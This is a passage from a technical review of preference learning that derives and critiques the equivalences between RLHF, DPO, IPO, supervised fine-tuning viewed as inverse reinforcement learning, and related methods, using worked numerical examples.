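If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the data need not include every pair, because a chain of comparisons linking all the completions is enough. But if no comparison includes the longer answer, the DPO loss fixes only the ratio of the probabilities of "No" and "Yes", and the longer answer can have any probability between 0 and 1. Its score under the reward model is equally unconstrained. Each possible score corresponds to one of the possible policies, so the two methods have the same set of solutions, but two training runs may reach different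 ones.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, proved that RLHF and DPO reach the same optimal policy even when preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, provided that some finite reward minimises the reward-model loss. The reward-model loss for a reward $r$ equals the DPO loss for the soft-optimal policy of $r$. If $r$ minimises the reward-model loss, its soft-optimal policy must also minimise the DPO loss, because any policy with a lower DPO loss would have an implicit reward with a lower reward-model loss.

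For example, suppose raters prefer the longer answer to "Yes" only 73.1 per cent of the time, and the other two preferences stay as they were. No rewards reproduce all three numbers. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting rewards are about 0, 0.68 and 1.37, and the optimal policy for them is (0.266, 0.316, 0.418). DPO reaches the same policy. When preferences do follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy that both methods reach is guaranteed to be optimal for a reward the raters actually have.

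The objection by Yang and colleagues concerns cases where the RLHF optimum gives a rejected completion a higher probability than the preferred one. The Moon example is such a case when $\beta$ is 4, because the RLHF optimum is then (0.412, 0.317, 0.271), which reverses the raters' ranking. DPO with the same $\beta$ and preferences reaches the same optimum, because its derivation does not require the optimum to rank completions as the raters do.

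Exact optimisation is the assumption most visibly violated in practice. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO got more reward than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, at every level of KL divergence from the reference policy, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. No policy can get more reward than the soft-optimal one at the same KL divergence, so PPO had not reached the optimum of its own objective. In a test on summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for PPO's.

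These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and later comparisons have often favoured online training. Neither fact contradicts the theorem, which describes only the policy each method would reach if optimisation were perfect. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* criticises theoretical work for relying on the closed form, because treating policy optimisation as an exact step leaves out any benefit from the reinforcement learning process.

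### When one completion always wins

The condition that a finite reward minimises the loss fails in an ordinary case, when one completion wins every comparison with another. A reward gap of $m$ then gives a loss of $\log(1+e^{-m})$, which is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.000045 at a gap of 10, and keeps falling as the gap grows. The best-fitting gap is therefore infinite, and the closed form gives the losing completion a probability of zero whatever the value of $\beta$. Azar and colleagues object that the KL penalty becomes weaker as preferences become more deterministic.

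This can happen even when raters are not unanimous. If 80 per cent of people prefer one answer, three independent comparisons will all favour it about half the time. If a dataset compares each pair only once, every observed preference is 0 or 1. The labels in the film-review experiment were deterministic by design, since the completion with the higher classifier score always won.

Azar and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,000 possible completions, a uniform reference policy and 1,000 random comparisons. The raters were indifferent between all the completions, so the correct policy was also uniform. At low $\beta$, DPO reduced the probability of some completions that had lost every comparison they appeared in to about $e^{-57}$, and raising $\beta$ did little to make the policy more uniform. The policy had a separate parameter for each completion. A language model shares weights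 across prompts, which may reduce the effect, but they did not test one.

Two-stage RLHF would have the same problem if the reward model were fitted exactly, because the gap would again be infinite. In practice, developers stop training the reward model early or penalise large rewards, which keeps the gap finite. For example, if a developer adds 0.01 times the squared gap to the loss for a pair in which the same response is always preferred, the gap settles at about 2.8 and $\beta$ controls the policy again. Azar and colleagues argue that DPO loses this protection by dropping the reward model.

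A developer can also stop DPO early. If training stops when the implicit reward gap is 2.8, the policy is the same one that RLHF would derive from an explicit gap of 2.8, so the closed form gives RLHF no advantage here. RLHF's robustness comes from the usual way of training reward models, which violates the assumption of exact optimisation. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) combines the two methods by training the policy to match an explicit reward model's scores. For a single preference pair, this prevents the rejected response's probability from being driven to zero, which happens under DPO.

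Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the reward with a win rate, the chance that raters prefer a completion to one drawn at random from a comparison policy. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty keeps its force. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$L_{\text{IPO}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

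*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that this sets the same target for every pair, an implicit reward gap of 1/2, no matter how strongly raters prefer one completion to the other. When there are two completions, the reference policy is uniform and one completion always wins, the winner's probability is as follows.

| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, or RLHF with an exactly fitted reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
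| RLHF with the penalised reward above | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| IPO | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.51 |

IPO has a different optimum from RLHF. In the Moon example, with $\beta=1$ and a uniform comparison policy, the three win rates are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, and the IPO optimum is (0.428, 0.315, 0.257). "Yes" remains the most likely completion because the win rates are much closer together than the rewards. IPO also doesn't constrain completions that nobody compared. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that IPO, like DPO, controls only ratios of probabilities, so with too few comparisons many policies are equally good and the policy can still drift from the reference.

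### Logits as a soft Q-function

The derivation of DPO treats a whole completion as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss at the level of tokens. As in the IRL setting, $s$ is the text so far, $a$ the next token and $s'$ the text with $a$ appended. The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the value of choosing $a$ now and following the soft-optimal policy afterwards. It satisfies the recursion

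$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},$$

with $V=0$ once the completion has ended, and the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

This is the recursion from maximum-entropy IRL with $\beta$ and the reference policy added. *From Credit Assignment to Entropy Regularization* (2018) had already proved a similar recursion for models that generate sequences, working backwards from the last token.

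A language model computes a number for each possible next token, called a logit, and turns the logits $\ell(s,a)$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{\ell(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\ell(s,a')}}.$$

This matches the formula for $\pi^*$ if $Q=\beta\ell$. Any language model's logits are therefore a soft Q-function, up to the factor $\beta$, and solving the recursion for $r(s,a)$ gives a reward for which the model is soft-optimal. This holds even without preference training, so the existence of such a reward is not evidence that people would endorse it.

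The Moon example shows the recursion at work. Two of the three answers begin with "No". The reference policy starts with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and after "No" it stops with probability 0.6 or adds the explanation with probability 0.4. Counting the explanation as one token, and giving all the reward at the end, the value of having written "No" is

$$V(\text{No})=\log\big(0.6\,e^{1}+0.4\,e^{2}\big)=1.523.$$

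The value of having written "Yes" is 0. The optimal policy therefore starts with "No" with probability

$$\frac{0.5\,e^{1.523}}{0.5\,e^{1.523}+0.5\,e^{0}}=0.821,$$

and then adds the explanation with probability 0.644. Multiplying these gives 0.529, as before. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) reaches the general result without the recursion, by summing the closed-form probabilities of all completions that share a beginning.

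The prompt-dependent constant has a counterpart at each token. Adding the same number to all the logits at one point in the text leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes $Q$ and the reward for individual tokens. Each token's reward changes by $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the text before and after the token and $\Phi$ is some function of that text. Summed over a completion, these changes cancel except for a term that depends only on the prompt, so they affect neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

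One natural choice of token reward is the implicit reward, $\beta\log\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$. In the longer answer, the implicit reward is 0.496 for "No" and 0.477 for the explanation, which add up to 0.973. "No" gets about half the credit, even though the reward came only at the end, because writing it raises the soft value from 1.027 to 1.523.

Rafailov and colleagues looked for this kind of credit assignment in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise forum posts. They introduced two errors into a correct summary about a job offer, changing the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards changed at the erroneous words and barely anywhere else, though the model had learned only from judgements of whole summaries. They presented this as a qualitative result from a few examples.

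Rafailov and colleagues also tested a prediction about search. Adding up $\beta\log\pi^*$ along a completion gives its total reward plus $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$, minus a constant for the prompt. The most probable completion is therefore the one with the highest reward, adjusted for its probability under the reference policy. They searched for it on 256 test prompts using beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial completions at each step. Five beams improved the win rate against the preferred human-labelled summaries by 10 to 15 per cent over a single beam. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell. They interpreted this as a sign of over-optimising an imperfect reward.

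## Supervised fine-tuning read as reward learning, 2024 to 2026

If a language model's logits are a soft Q-function however the model was trained, then an SFT model also has an implicit reward. Between 2024 and 2026 several groups built on this idea. Some proved that SFT on demonstrations is a way of inferring a reward (claim B). Others used the inferred reward to connect demonstrations with preferences, which leads towards claim C. The algebra is short and mostly correct, but it proves less than the papers' titles suggest.

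### Matching the demonstrators' distribution

Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which distance SFT minimises between the model and the demonstrators' policy, $\pi_E$. Over whole completions it is the forward KL divergence, as for any maximum-likelihood fit, and comparing the two policies one token at a time gives the same loss. Comparing their occupancy measures gives a different loss, in which each token counts once for every partial completion that contains it, so the tokens of a three-token answer get weights of 3, 2 and 1. Sun suggests that the extra weight on early tokens could guard against compounding errors. The weights matter only when the policy class or the data are limited, because otherwise the model reaches $\pi_E$ with either weighting.

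Despite the paper's title, Sun does not recover a reward from SFT. Sun argues that developers want good answers and have little need for the exact reward behind the demonstrations.

### From a distance to a reward

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, brought the reward in. They start from any f-divergence, a family of distances that each come from a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, and add the KL penalty from RLHF:

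$$\min_\pi\;D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)=\sum_y\pi_E(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_E(y\mid x)}\right).$$

They work token by token, but the steps are the same if a whole completion counts as one action.

The reward enters through the convex conjugate of $f$, which is $f^*(t)=\sup_{u\ge0}[ut-f(u)]$. The conjugate determines the original function, because $f(u)=\sup_t[ut-f^*(t)]$. Substituting this into the divergence adds a maximisation over one number $t$ for each completion. Wang and colleagues rename $t$ as $-r$ and exchange the order of the minimum and the maximum, which convexity permits, as it did in Ho and Ermon's proof. Apart from an overall sign, the problem becomes

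$$\min_r\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[f^*(-r)\big]+\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

The inner maximisation is the RLHF objective. Its solution is the soft-optimal policy $\pi_r$ and its value is $\beta\log Z$.

Now choose a divergence for which $f^*(t)=t$. The expression to minimise is then $-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]+\beta\log Z$. Since $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z$, the two terms in $Z$ cancel and leave

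$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log\pi_r]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}].$$

The second term does not depend on $r$, so this is the SFT loss multiplied by $\beta$. Wang and colleagues choose total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and conclude that SFT learns an implicit reward of the same form as DPO's.

### Where the total-variation step holds

For total variation, $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$. Working out the conjugate gives

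$$f^*(t)=\begin{cases}-\tfrac12 & t<-\tfrac12\\ t & -\tfrac12\le t\le\tfrac12\\ \infty & t>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues list it as $t$ with no limits. The limits matter because $t=-r$, so a reward below $-\tfrac12$ incurs an infinite penalty and a reward above $\tfrac12$ gains nothing extra. The rewards of two completions can therefore usefully differ by at most 1.

In the earlier question about the Moon, suppose the rewards are 0, 1 and 2 for "Yes", "No" and the longer answer, and $\beta=1$. If the demonstrators sample from the soft-optimal policy, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), SFT reproduces that distribution. But the rewards span 2, twice the permitted range, and the policy that minimises total variation plus the KL penalty is (0.339, 0.292, 0.369), because the penalty pulls it back towards the reference policy.

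With the same demonstrators, the implicit rewards shrink in proportion to $\beta$, and the two methods agree exactly when $\beta$ is 0.5 or less. For real completions, $\beta$ must be much smaller. If the log ratio of the demonstrators' probability to the reference policy's varies by 100 across completions, $\beta$ must be 0.01 or less. If the reference policy can produce a completion that the demonstrators never write, no $\beta$ is small enough. Applying the divergence token by token still leaves a limit, but on each token's reward.

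The derivation is easy to repair. The function whose conjugate equals $t$ everywhere is zero at $u=1$ and infinite elsewhere, so the "distance" is zero when the policies match and infinite when they don't. This is Ho and Ermon's case of a constant regulariser, where the learner has to match the expert exactly. Only one policy is then allowed, so the KL penalty cannot change which policy is optimal. The exact-match requirement directly explains why the penalty contributes no gradient to SFT, which Wang and colleagues notice and treat as a defect of SFT.

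Wang and colleagues also assume that, at the start of training, the reward equals the soft value of the prompt and the soft value of every later state is zero. Every completion then has the same reward, so the reference policy is optimal. The assumption is harmless because the minimum of the loss does not depend on where training starts. It also adds little to their description of SFT as a search through the set of policies that are optimal for some reward, because that set includes every policy that gives all completions a nonzero probability.

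Their experiments concern the path that training takes. They reasoned that if SFT has no penalty to keep the model near its starting point, a smaller learning rate might have the same effect. They cut the rate from the usual $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$ for Llama-3-8B and $10^{-6}$ for Mistral-7B, then ran DPO as before. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers and a correction removes its bias towards long ones, the win rate after DPO rose from 17.3 to 19.4 per cent for Llama and from 15.6 to 21.5 per cent for Mistral. This is useful in practice, but a smaller learning rate does not change the minimum of the SFT loss. The gain is consistent with the theory about the missing penalty, but equally consistent with ordinary overfitting at the higher rate.

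Wang and colleagues also trained with losses from two other divergences, Pearson $\chi^2$ and squared Hellinger. On AlpacaEval 2, both losses gave slightly worse results after SFT but slightly better results after DPO, with Mistral reaching 23.1 and 23.6 per cent. The losses they list omit the soft value of the prompt, which their derivation subtracts, so the experiment does not test the exact objectives.

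### The dense reward in an SFT model

Li and colleagues reach the SFT loss by another route, inverse soft Q-learning, which searches over Q-functions instead of rewards. With $\beta=1$, a uniform reference policy and no discounting of later tokens, its objective is

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Each term in the sum is the token reward that $Q$ implies. If we add and subtract $V(s_t)$ inside the sum, the differences $V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$ cancel along the completion except for $V(s_0)$, which the last term of $J$ removes. The remaining sum of $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)$ equals the sum of $\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, so maximising $J$ is the same as minimising the SFT loss.

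The result is correct but not really new. The first part of $J$ is the average reward of the demonstrations and $V(s_0)$ is $\log Z$, so $J$ is the 2008 maximum-entropy likelihood in different notation. Li and colleagues assume what they call a linear conjugate, which again means that the reward has no regulariser.

They then prove a theorem that bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy. The theorem assumes a strongly convex regulariser, one that curves upwards everywhere. SFT has no such regulariser, so the theorem does not apply to the reward that SFT learns. The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the learner matches the demonstrators exactly at the optimum. This forces the optimal reward to be the one the regulariser penalises least, which for a squared penalty is zero, whatever the demonstrators did. The bound still holds if the policy's error is its distance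 from the regularised optimum instead of from the demonstrators.

What Li and colleagues add in practice is a way to use the reward. The log-probability of a token under the SFT model equals the token's reward plus the change in soft value, so it gives the same optimal policy as the reward itself. Used alone, it has a flaw: every log-probability is zero or negative, so the model can improve its total by stopping early. They subtract the log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through SFT:

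$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s).$$

In one example, a correct solution to a wage problem was changed to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward fell at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens.

They ran SFT on four base models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with 100,000 demonstrations, then continued with reinforcement learning on $\hat r$, using the same prompts. GPT-4o preferred the resulting models to the SFT models in 55 to 67 per cent of comparisons on three sets of prompts. Without the halfway checkpoint the figure was 40 to 51 per cent, so the extra training mostly made the models worse. Adding back an estimate of the soft value from the logits also made the results worse, as expected, since adding a constant to the logits changes the estimate but not the policy.

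At first sight these gains support the idea that SFT learns a useful reward. But claim B predicts no gain at all. An SFT model is already soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities, and exact reinforcement learning on them, with an entropy bonus and $\beta=1$, would return the same model. The improvement has to come from doing something else. With the SFT model as the reference policy, the soft-optimal policy for $\hat r$ is proportional to

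$$\pi_{\text{SFT}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}}{\pi_{\text{half}}}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which carries on in the direction that the second half of SFT was already going. Suppose the halfway checkpoint in the Moon example is (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and SFT ends at (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). With $\beta=1$, training on $\hat r$ then leads to (0.098, 0.260, 0.642). The best answer becomes more common than in the demonstrations. Li and colleagues used a KL weight of only 0.00001, so their training could go much further than this. The method works, when it does, by leaving the optimum that the two routes share.

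### A reward for matching the demonstration

A second line of work compares gradients instead of objectives. Reinforcement learning raises expected reward by following the policy gradient, the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$ over the model's own samples. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, write the SFT gradient for a demonstration $y^*$ in this form:

$$\nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

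The numerator is a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration and 0 for anything else. The identity holds because only $y^*$ contributes to the average, and its probability cancels the denominator. So SFT is a policy gradient with a reward of $1/\pi(y^*\mid x)$ for the demonstration, which changes with the policy. A demonstration with probability 0.5 has a weight of 2, and one with probability 0.01 has a weight of 100.

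Gan and colleagues attribute exploding gradients and rote memorisation to this weight. The claim about exploding gradients is doubtful. SFT never samples from the model, so a rare match with a weight of 100 never occurs in training. For a single token, the derivative of $\log\pi(y^*)$ with respect to any logit always lies between $-1$ and 1.

The weight controls how much the model learns from demonstrations to which it assigns low probability. When the model gives the demonstrated token a probability of 0.01, SFT pushes up that token's logit with a gradient of 0.99. With a fixed reward of 1 for a match, the expected gradient would be 0.0099, because the model would produce the token only 1% of the time.

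Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a 2025 method that *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) analyses, removes the inverse-probability weight from the SFT gradient by multiplying each term by the model's probability. Since $\pi\,\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi$, DFT maximises the average probability of the demonstrated text, whereas SFT maximises the average log-probability. These objectives have different optima. If demonstrators give the three answers about the Moon with probabilities (0.179, 0.292, 0.529), DFT's optimum is (0, 0, 1). SFT therefore needs the weight to reproduce the demonstrators' distribution instead of only their most common answer.

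Zhu and colleagues found that DFT concentrates on a shrinking part of the training data and drifts away from the base model. With 10,000 training examples, DFT raised a Qwen model's average on five mathematics tests to 27.8 per cent, against 16.7 for SFT. On medical questions, a Llama model trained with DFT scored 29.2, below both SFT at 33.4 and the base model at 31.4. A plausible reason is that the medical facts were new to the model, and DFT learns least from text to which the model assigns low probability. Adding a KL penalty for moving away from the base model raised the medical score to 42.0.

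Zhu and colleagues also relate SFT to reinforcement learning through a bound. Suppose the demonstrations are the successful completions among samples from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which succeeds with probability $c$. Let $J(\pi)$ be the success rate of the policy in training. Because $u\ge1+\log u$ for every positive $u$,

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;c\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}\!\left[1+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

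SFT maximises the right-hand side of the inequality. The two sides and their gradients are equal at $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so SFT on a model's own successes and reinforcement learning initially move the policy in the same direction. The bound loosens as the policy moves away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Zhu and colleagues omit the constants from the inequality, which makes it trivially true, since a success rate is never negative and a log-probability is never positive.

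### Self-play

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) looks like preference learning but needs only demonstrations. It samples a completion from the model, treats it as the rejected answer and the demonstration as the preferred one, and applies the DPO loss. Swamy and colleagues proved that a linear version of SPIN, which uses the reward gap itself in place of the log-sigmoid, has the same expected gradient as SFT. The samples contribute the extra term

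$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Sampling adds noise and compute but changes nothing on average. Unlike the results on preference data, this result requires no assumption about what the policy class can express.

It does need fresh samples at every step. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes SPIN as it is usually run, with samples from the model at the start of each round. With these samples, the linear loss has no minimum. In the Moon example, the reference policy outputs "Yes" half the time and the demonstrators say it only 18 per cent of the time, so the loss keeps falling as the probability of "Yes" goes to zero.

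The log-sigmoid prevents this, but the two methods are then no longer exactly equal. At the start of a round, every reward gap is zero and every pair gets a weight of one half, so the first step goes in the same average direction as an SFT step. After that, pairs that the model already separates well get less weight, and the two methods' updates differ. If the model already matches the demonstrators, the gradient is zero and neither method changes the model.

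### Every policy has a reward

The derivations by Wang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues both start with a search over rewards, replace each reward with its soft-optimal policy, and arrive at the SFT loss. The replacement loses no generality, because policies and rewards correspond one to one, up to a constant for each prompt. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the reward for a policy $\pi$ is $\log\pi$.

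The same proof therefore works for any demonstrations, good or bad. If demonstrators answer "Yes" 80 per cent of the time, "No" 15 per cent and the longer answer 5 per cent, SFT learns implicit rewards of 0.47, $-0.69$ and $-1.39$, so the false answer, "Yes", gets the highest reward. This reward explains what the demonstrators wrote, but people may not endorse it.

The demonstrations also do not determine the reward on their own. The distribution (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) implies rewards of 0, 1 and 2 if the reference policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but 0, 0.49 and 1.08 if the reference policy is uniform. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the gaps between rewards. Comparisons could distinguish the two sets of rewards, because raters with the first set would prefer the longer answer over "Yes" 88 per cent of the time, and raters with the second set 75 per cent.

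Zeng and colleagues argue for IRL by writing it as SFT with the added constraint that the policy must be optimal under some reward. They expect this constraint to improve generalisation. If the reward can be any function, however, the constraint rules out no policy that SFT could reach with finite logits. The constraint helps only when the reward class is smaller than the policy class, which was Ng and Russell's original reason for wanting a reward.

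Their experiment still shows a gain. They started from a Mistral model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, a set of synthetic dialogues, and trained it further on the same demonstrations. Two rounds of IRL with a separate reward network raised its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 5.37 to 6.60. One round of SPIN instead raised it to 6.16, but a second lowered it to 3.29. They didn't give the starting model extra SFT for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reward network and how much from further training or from learning on the model's own samples.

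### When demonstrations and preferences share a reward

Claim C needs more than a common form. Zeng and colleagues set out the model behind it, in which one reward $r$ explains both kinds of data:

$$\ell_{\text{demo}}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big],\qquad \ell_{\text{pref}}(r)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

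Suppose the demonstrations and preference comparisons both come from a true reward $r^*$, with unlimited data and exact optimisation. If demonstrators sample from $\pi_{r^*}$, SFT with a rich enough policy class recovers that distribution. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same reward, and their comparisons link all the completions, RLHF recovers $r^*$ up to a constant that doesn't affect the optimal policy, so it also reaches $\pi_{r^*}$. This proves claim C under these assumptions.

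In the Moon example, RLHF with $\beta=1$ reaches the policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) from the raters' choices. The policy SFT reaches depends entirely on how the demonstrators write.

| How demonstrators write | SFT ends at | RLHF ends at |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal, same β and reference policy | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| Soft-optimal, uniform reference policy | (0.090, 0.245, 0.665) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
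| Soft-optimal, β = 0.5 | (0.037, 0.163, 0.801) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |
| Always the best answer | (0, 0, 1) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) |

All four groups of demonstrators have the same reward function as the raters and differ only in how they use it to choose what to write. The equivalence fails for three of them. The last row is probably closest to what developers want, since they usually tell writers to give the best answer they can. RLHF approaches that behavior only as $\beta$ goes to zero.

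In the last row, the SFT policy earns an average reward of 2, compared with 1.35 for RLHF, so the disagreement does not make SFT the worse method. RLHF still scores higher on its own objective, which subtracts the KL penalty. Staying near the reference policy helps if that policy contains information that the demonstrations leave out; otherwise, the penalty only preserves the reference policy's mistakes.

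Claim C also requires raters to judge answers by the reward alone, whereas how often demonstrators write an answer also depends on the reference policy. In the first row, demonstrators write "No" 1.63 times as often as "Yes", so raters who prefer answers in proportion to how often they would write them would choose "No" 62 per cent of the time. Claim C requires 73 per cent. Zeng and colleagues note that the two ways of rating agree when the reference policy is uniform. With the example's reference policy, such raters would lead RLHF to (0.316, 0.310, 0.374), because the reference policy would count twice.

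The usual training pipeline also breaks the equivalence because it uses the SFT model as the reference for RLHF, whereas Claim C assumes that both routes have the same reference policy. Even with perfect data of both kinds, if SFT has already reached $\pi_{r^*}$, RLHF multiplies the policy by $e^{r^*/\beta}$ again. This has the same effect as halving $\beta$ and changes the policy to (0.037, 0.163, 0.801).

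Some evidence bears on whether real demonstrations and preferences share a reward. Zeng and colleagues fitted a single reward model to both kinds of data by maximising a weighted sum of the two likelihoods. The model picked the better answer in 72.6 per cent of the test pairs in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 71.2 per cent for a model fitted to preferences alone. Most of the gain came from reasoning questions, and accuracy on difficult chat questions fell slightly. So the demonstrations held some information about which answers the benchmark labels as better, but only a little that the preferences lacked.

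Wang and colleagues split their data into four parts and alternated between SFT and DPO. The first three DPO stages raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 to 8.1, 11.9 and 13.3 per cent, and the SFT stage after each one lowered it back to about 5 per cent. They concluded that the two objectives conflict in this setting, and suggested that demonstrations closer to optimal behaviour might remove the conflict.

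Most of this pattern would have appeared even if demonstrators and raters had shared the same reward. If each DPO stage takes the preceding SFT model as its reference, DPO moves the Moon policy from (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) to (0.037, 0.163, 0.801), and the next round of SFT moves it back. The average reward rises to 1.76 and then falls back to 1.35. The fourth DPO stage is harder to explain this way, because it left the win rate at 5.0 per cent.

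## The 2025 theorems that RLHF is maximum likelihood by a longer route

The 2023 argument that DPO and RLHF agree assumed a policy that could give any probability to any completion, which no real network can do. In March 2025, Swamy and colleagues proved a version of claim A that allows the policy class to be small or badly suited to the data, as long as the reward model can express exactly the same functions. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026. The proofs take a few lines each, and nearly everything of interest is in the condition on the reward model.

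### Rewards made of log probabilities

Let $\Pi$ be the policy class, meaning all the policies that a given network can represent. Swamy and colleagues turn each policy into a reward by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens:

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\log\pi(y\mid x),\qquad \mathcal R(\Pi)=\{r_\pi:\pi\in\Pi\}.$$

This is the implicit reward with $\beta=1$ and no reference policy. Each policy gives one reward, and exponentiating the reward gives the policy back.

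Given a set of comparisons, direct fitting looks for the policies in $\Pi$ that maximise

$$\sum_i\log\sigma\big(r_\pi(x_i,y_{w,i})-r_\pi(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

RLHF first maximises the same sum over a class $\mathcal R$ of explicit rewards, then searches $\Pi$ for the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy. The entropy bonus replaces the KL penalty until the reference policy is reintroduced below. Either search can have several solutions, so the theorems compare sets of optima.

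### Reinforcement learning as a projection

The proofs depend on a lemma about the reinforcement learning stage. For a reward $r$, let $\pi^*_r=e^{r}/Z$ be its soft-optimal policy among all conceivable policies. The lemma is that reinforcement learning within $\Pi$ finds the member of $\Pi$ closest to $\pi^*_r$ in reverse KL. It follows from the identity behind the 2023 closed form. With $\beta=1$ and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty, that identity becomes

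$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_r)=\log Z-\big(\mathbb E_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\big).$$

Since $\log Z$ and its average over prompts are the same for every policy, a higher score always means a smaller distance, both for a single prompt and on average.

The identity can therefore also be used to rank policies in a class that does not contain $\pi^*_r$. For the three answers about the Moon, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, $\log Z=2.41$. Answering at random scores 2.10 and always giving the longer answer scores 2.00, so their distances from $\pi^*_r$ are 0.31 and 0.41. If a network could represent only those two policies, reinforcement learning would produce the random one.

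### The theorem without a reference policy

By Theorem 2.2 of Swamy and colleagues, RLHF and direct fitting have the same set of optimal policies if $\mathcal R=\mathcal R(\Pi)$ and every optimisation is exact.

1. Both methods maximise the same sum over the same set of functions. The best rewards are therefore exactly the log probabilities of the best directly fitted policies.
2. Take any of the best rewards, $\hat r$. By step 1, some directly fitted policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies $\hat r=\log\hat\pi$.
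3. The soft-optimal policy for $\hat r$ is $e^{\log\hat\pi}$ divided by its sum over completions. The numerator is $\hat\pi$ and the sum is 1, so the soft-optimal policy is $\hat\pi$ itself.
4. By the lemma, reinforcement learning returns the member of $\Pi$ closest to $\hat\pi$. Since $\hat\pi$ belongs to $\Pi$, it is at distance zero and every other policy is further away. Reinforcement learning returns $\hat\pi$.
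5. The same steps work for each of the best rewards, and each directly fitted policy corresponds to one of them. The two sets of policies are therefore equal.

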